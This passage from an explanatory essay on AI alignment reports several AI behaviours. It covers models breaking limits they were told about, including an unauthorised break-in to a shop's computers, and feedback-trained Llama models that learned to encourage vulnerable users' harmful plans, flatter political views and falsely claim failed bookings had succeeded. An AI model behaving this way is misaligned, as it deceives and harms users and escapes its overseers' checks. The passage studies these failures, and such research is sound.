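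Public evidence can establish that a model broke a limit it had been told about, and occasionally that it had noticed the limit, but it can't yet show why the model broke it. To investigate, researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation whether the action was allowed, which would reveal whether it misunderstood the limit. They could repeat the limit just before the decision, which should prevent the violation if the model had simply lost track of the limit. They could also vary whether the user will see a log of every action. If the model stays within its limits only when someone can check, it understands them well enough, and misunderstanding doesn't explain the violations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, and linking their results case by case would be more informative than a score for each.

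### Using what it knows against the user

A model can also learn to exploit people without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. Meta had already given this small model safety training. After each round of conversations, the researchers adjusted the model towards replies that users had liked and away from those they had disliked.

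When every simulated user gave feedback that a model could game, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told the model, as if it were a therapist, about temptations such as drugs or theft, and it learned to encourage them. In another, users asked about politics, and the model learned to infer their opinions from the questions and agree strongly, however extreme the views. This is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the cost of accuracy or their interests. It depends on modelling the user, because a model has to infer an opinion before it can agree with it.

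In a third setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip.

Real users vary, and many prefer a therapist who tells them unwelcome truths. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users exploitable, giving them background details that suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did this even when the exploitable users weren't described as gullible, so it could identify them by other cues.

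Training on user feedback favours a model that adapts its answers to what each user rewards. Suppose 98% of users reward only honest advice and the other 2% reward only encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs up 98% of the time, one that encourages everyone gets 2%, and one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets 100%. To the company, the change from 98% to 100% looks like a small improvement in satisfaction.

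Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

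Williams and colleagues also read the model's private reasoning about exploitable users, which nearly always justified encouraging them as good for their wellbeing. But the same model gave sound advice to otherwise identical users whose profiles described them as independent. Its idea of wellbeing had therefore shifted towards whatever earned a reward, and the model had not simply misunderstood what was good for users. This is one cause for caution about the reasons GPT-6 Astra wrote down.

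These were small models from 2024, although Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Language models also played all the users, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setting where the model advises people on risky decisions is unrealistic. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but point to a study that year by Wen and colleagues, in which preference training made models better at misleading human raters. The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't show how often commercial training does.

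An assistant that remembers its users carries such cues from one conversation to the next. Williams and colleagues suggest that, through feedback and memory, a user might even teach a model harmful habits that appear only with that user's profile. Memory also has benefits, since a father shouldn't have to explain every time that his daughter carries her laptop. A company could test whether memory makes an assistant more sycophantic by asking the same questions with and without the user's profile, then comparing the answers with both the facts and the user's opinions. Satisfaction scores wouldn't reveal the difference, because people tend to like being agreed with.

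Better theory of mind therefore has both benefits and risks. An assistant has to understand what a customer believes to correct a false belief or to plant one. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5 usually managed to plant false beliefs. But keeping models bad at understanding people would deprive customers of the benefits and still leave much of the risk. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion games, o3 often persuaded people without choosing the right facts for them, so it could probably also mislead them without understanding them well.

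Changing what training rewards makes more sense. The simulated users in the booking setting gave their thumbs up before they could discover they had no ticket. Feedback from the day of the flight would penalise the lie that the booking had succeeded. It would not penalise the advice to stay at home, because a user who took that advice would never learn that the booking had failed.

### Whether preferences are the right target

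This section has so far assumed that an aligned assistant should satisfy its user's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, because what people want is unstable, incomplete and subject to norms. It proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and having the people it affects agree on those standards.

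People's preferences are unstable, as discussed in earlier sections. People often changed their minds about the same two lives within weeks, and shoppers form new preferences when they see new products. If an assistant's advice can change what people want, the assistant can satisfy them by making them want whatever is easiest to supply.

A more technical problem is that preferences can be incomplete. Suppose the father can't say whether he prefers a light laptop or one with a much better screen. If he valued them equally, taking $10 off the light one would make him prefer it, but often he remains just as torn. No pair of utilities can represent this, because equal utilities would become unequal once the discount raised one of them. An assistant that assigns utilities anyway will treat one laptop as clearly better even though he finds the choice difficult.

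Norms matter because a user wanting something doesn't always justify helping them get it. A father might want to read his daughter's private messages, and an assistant that understood this perfectly would still have to consider her interests. He might also be delighted with a discount that the assistant got by breaking into the shop's computers. GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised actions were failures even if some users would have liked the results.

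A defender of preferences can answer much of this. An assistance game already allows for uncertainty about what someone wants, and designers could extend it to wants that change over time. The target could be the preferences a person would have if well informed and not manipulated, which would rule out the worst of what Llama learned. The daughter and the shop also have preferences, which have to be weighed against the father's. Above all, relying on preferences leaves the decision with the person concerned. If a company writes the standards for a role instead, it may override its customers in the name of what a good assistant should do. If the people affected have to agree on the standards, then the standards also depend on what those people want.

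But informed preferences are hard to observe. Someone has to decide how much information is enough, which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and how to weigh the father's wishes against his daughter's, and these are decisions about norms. Standards can require an assistant to mention a laptop's weight and to admit that a deal looks suspicious, but they don't determine whether this father should buy the light laptop or the one with the better screen, so the assistant still has to find out what he wants.
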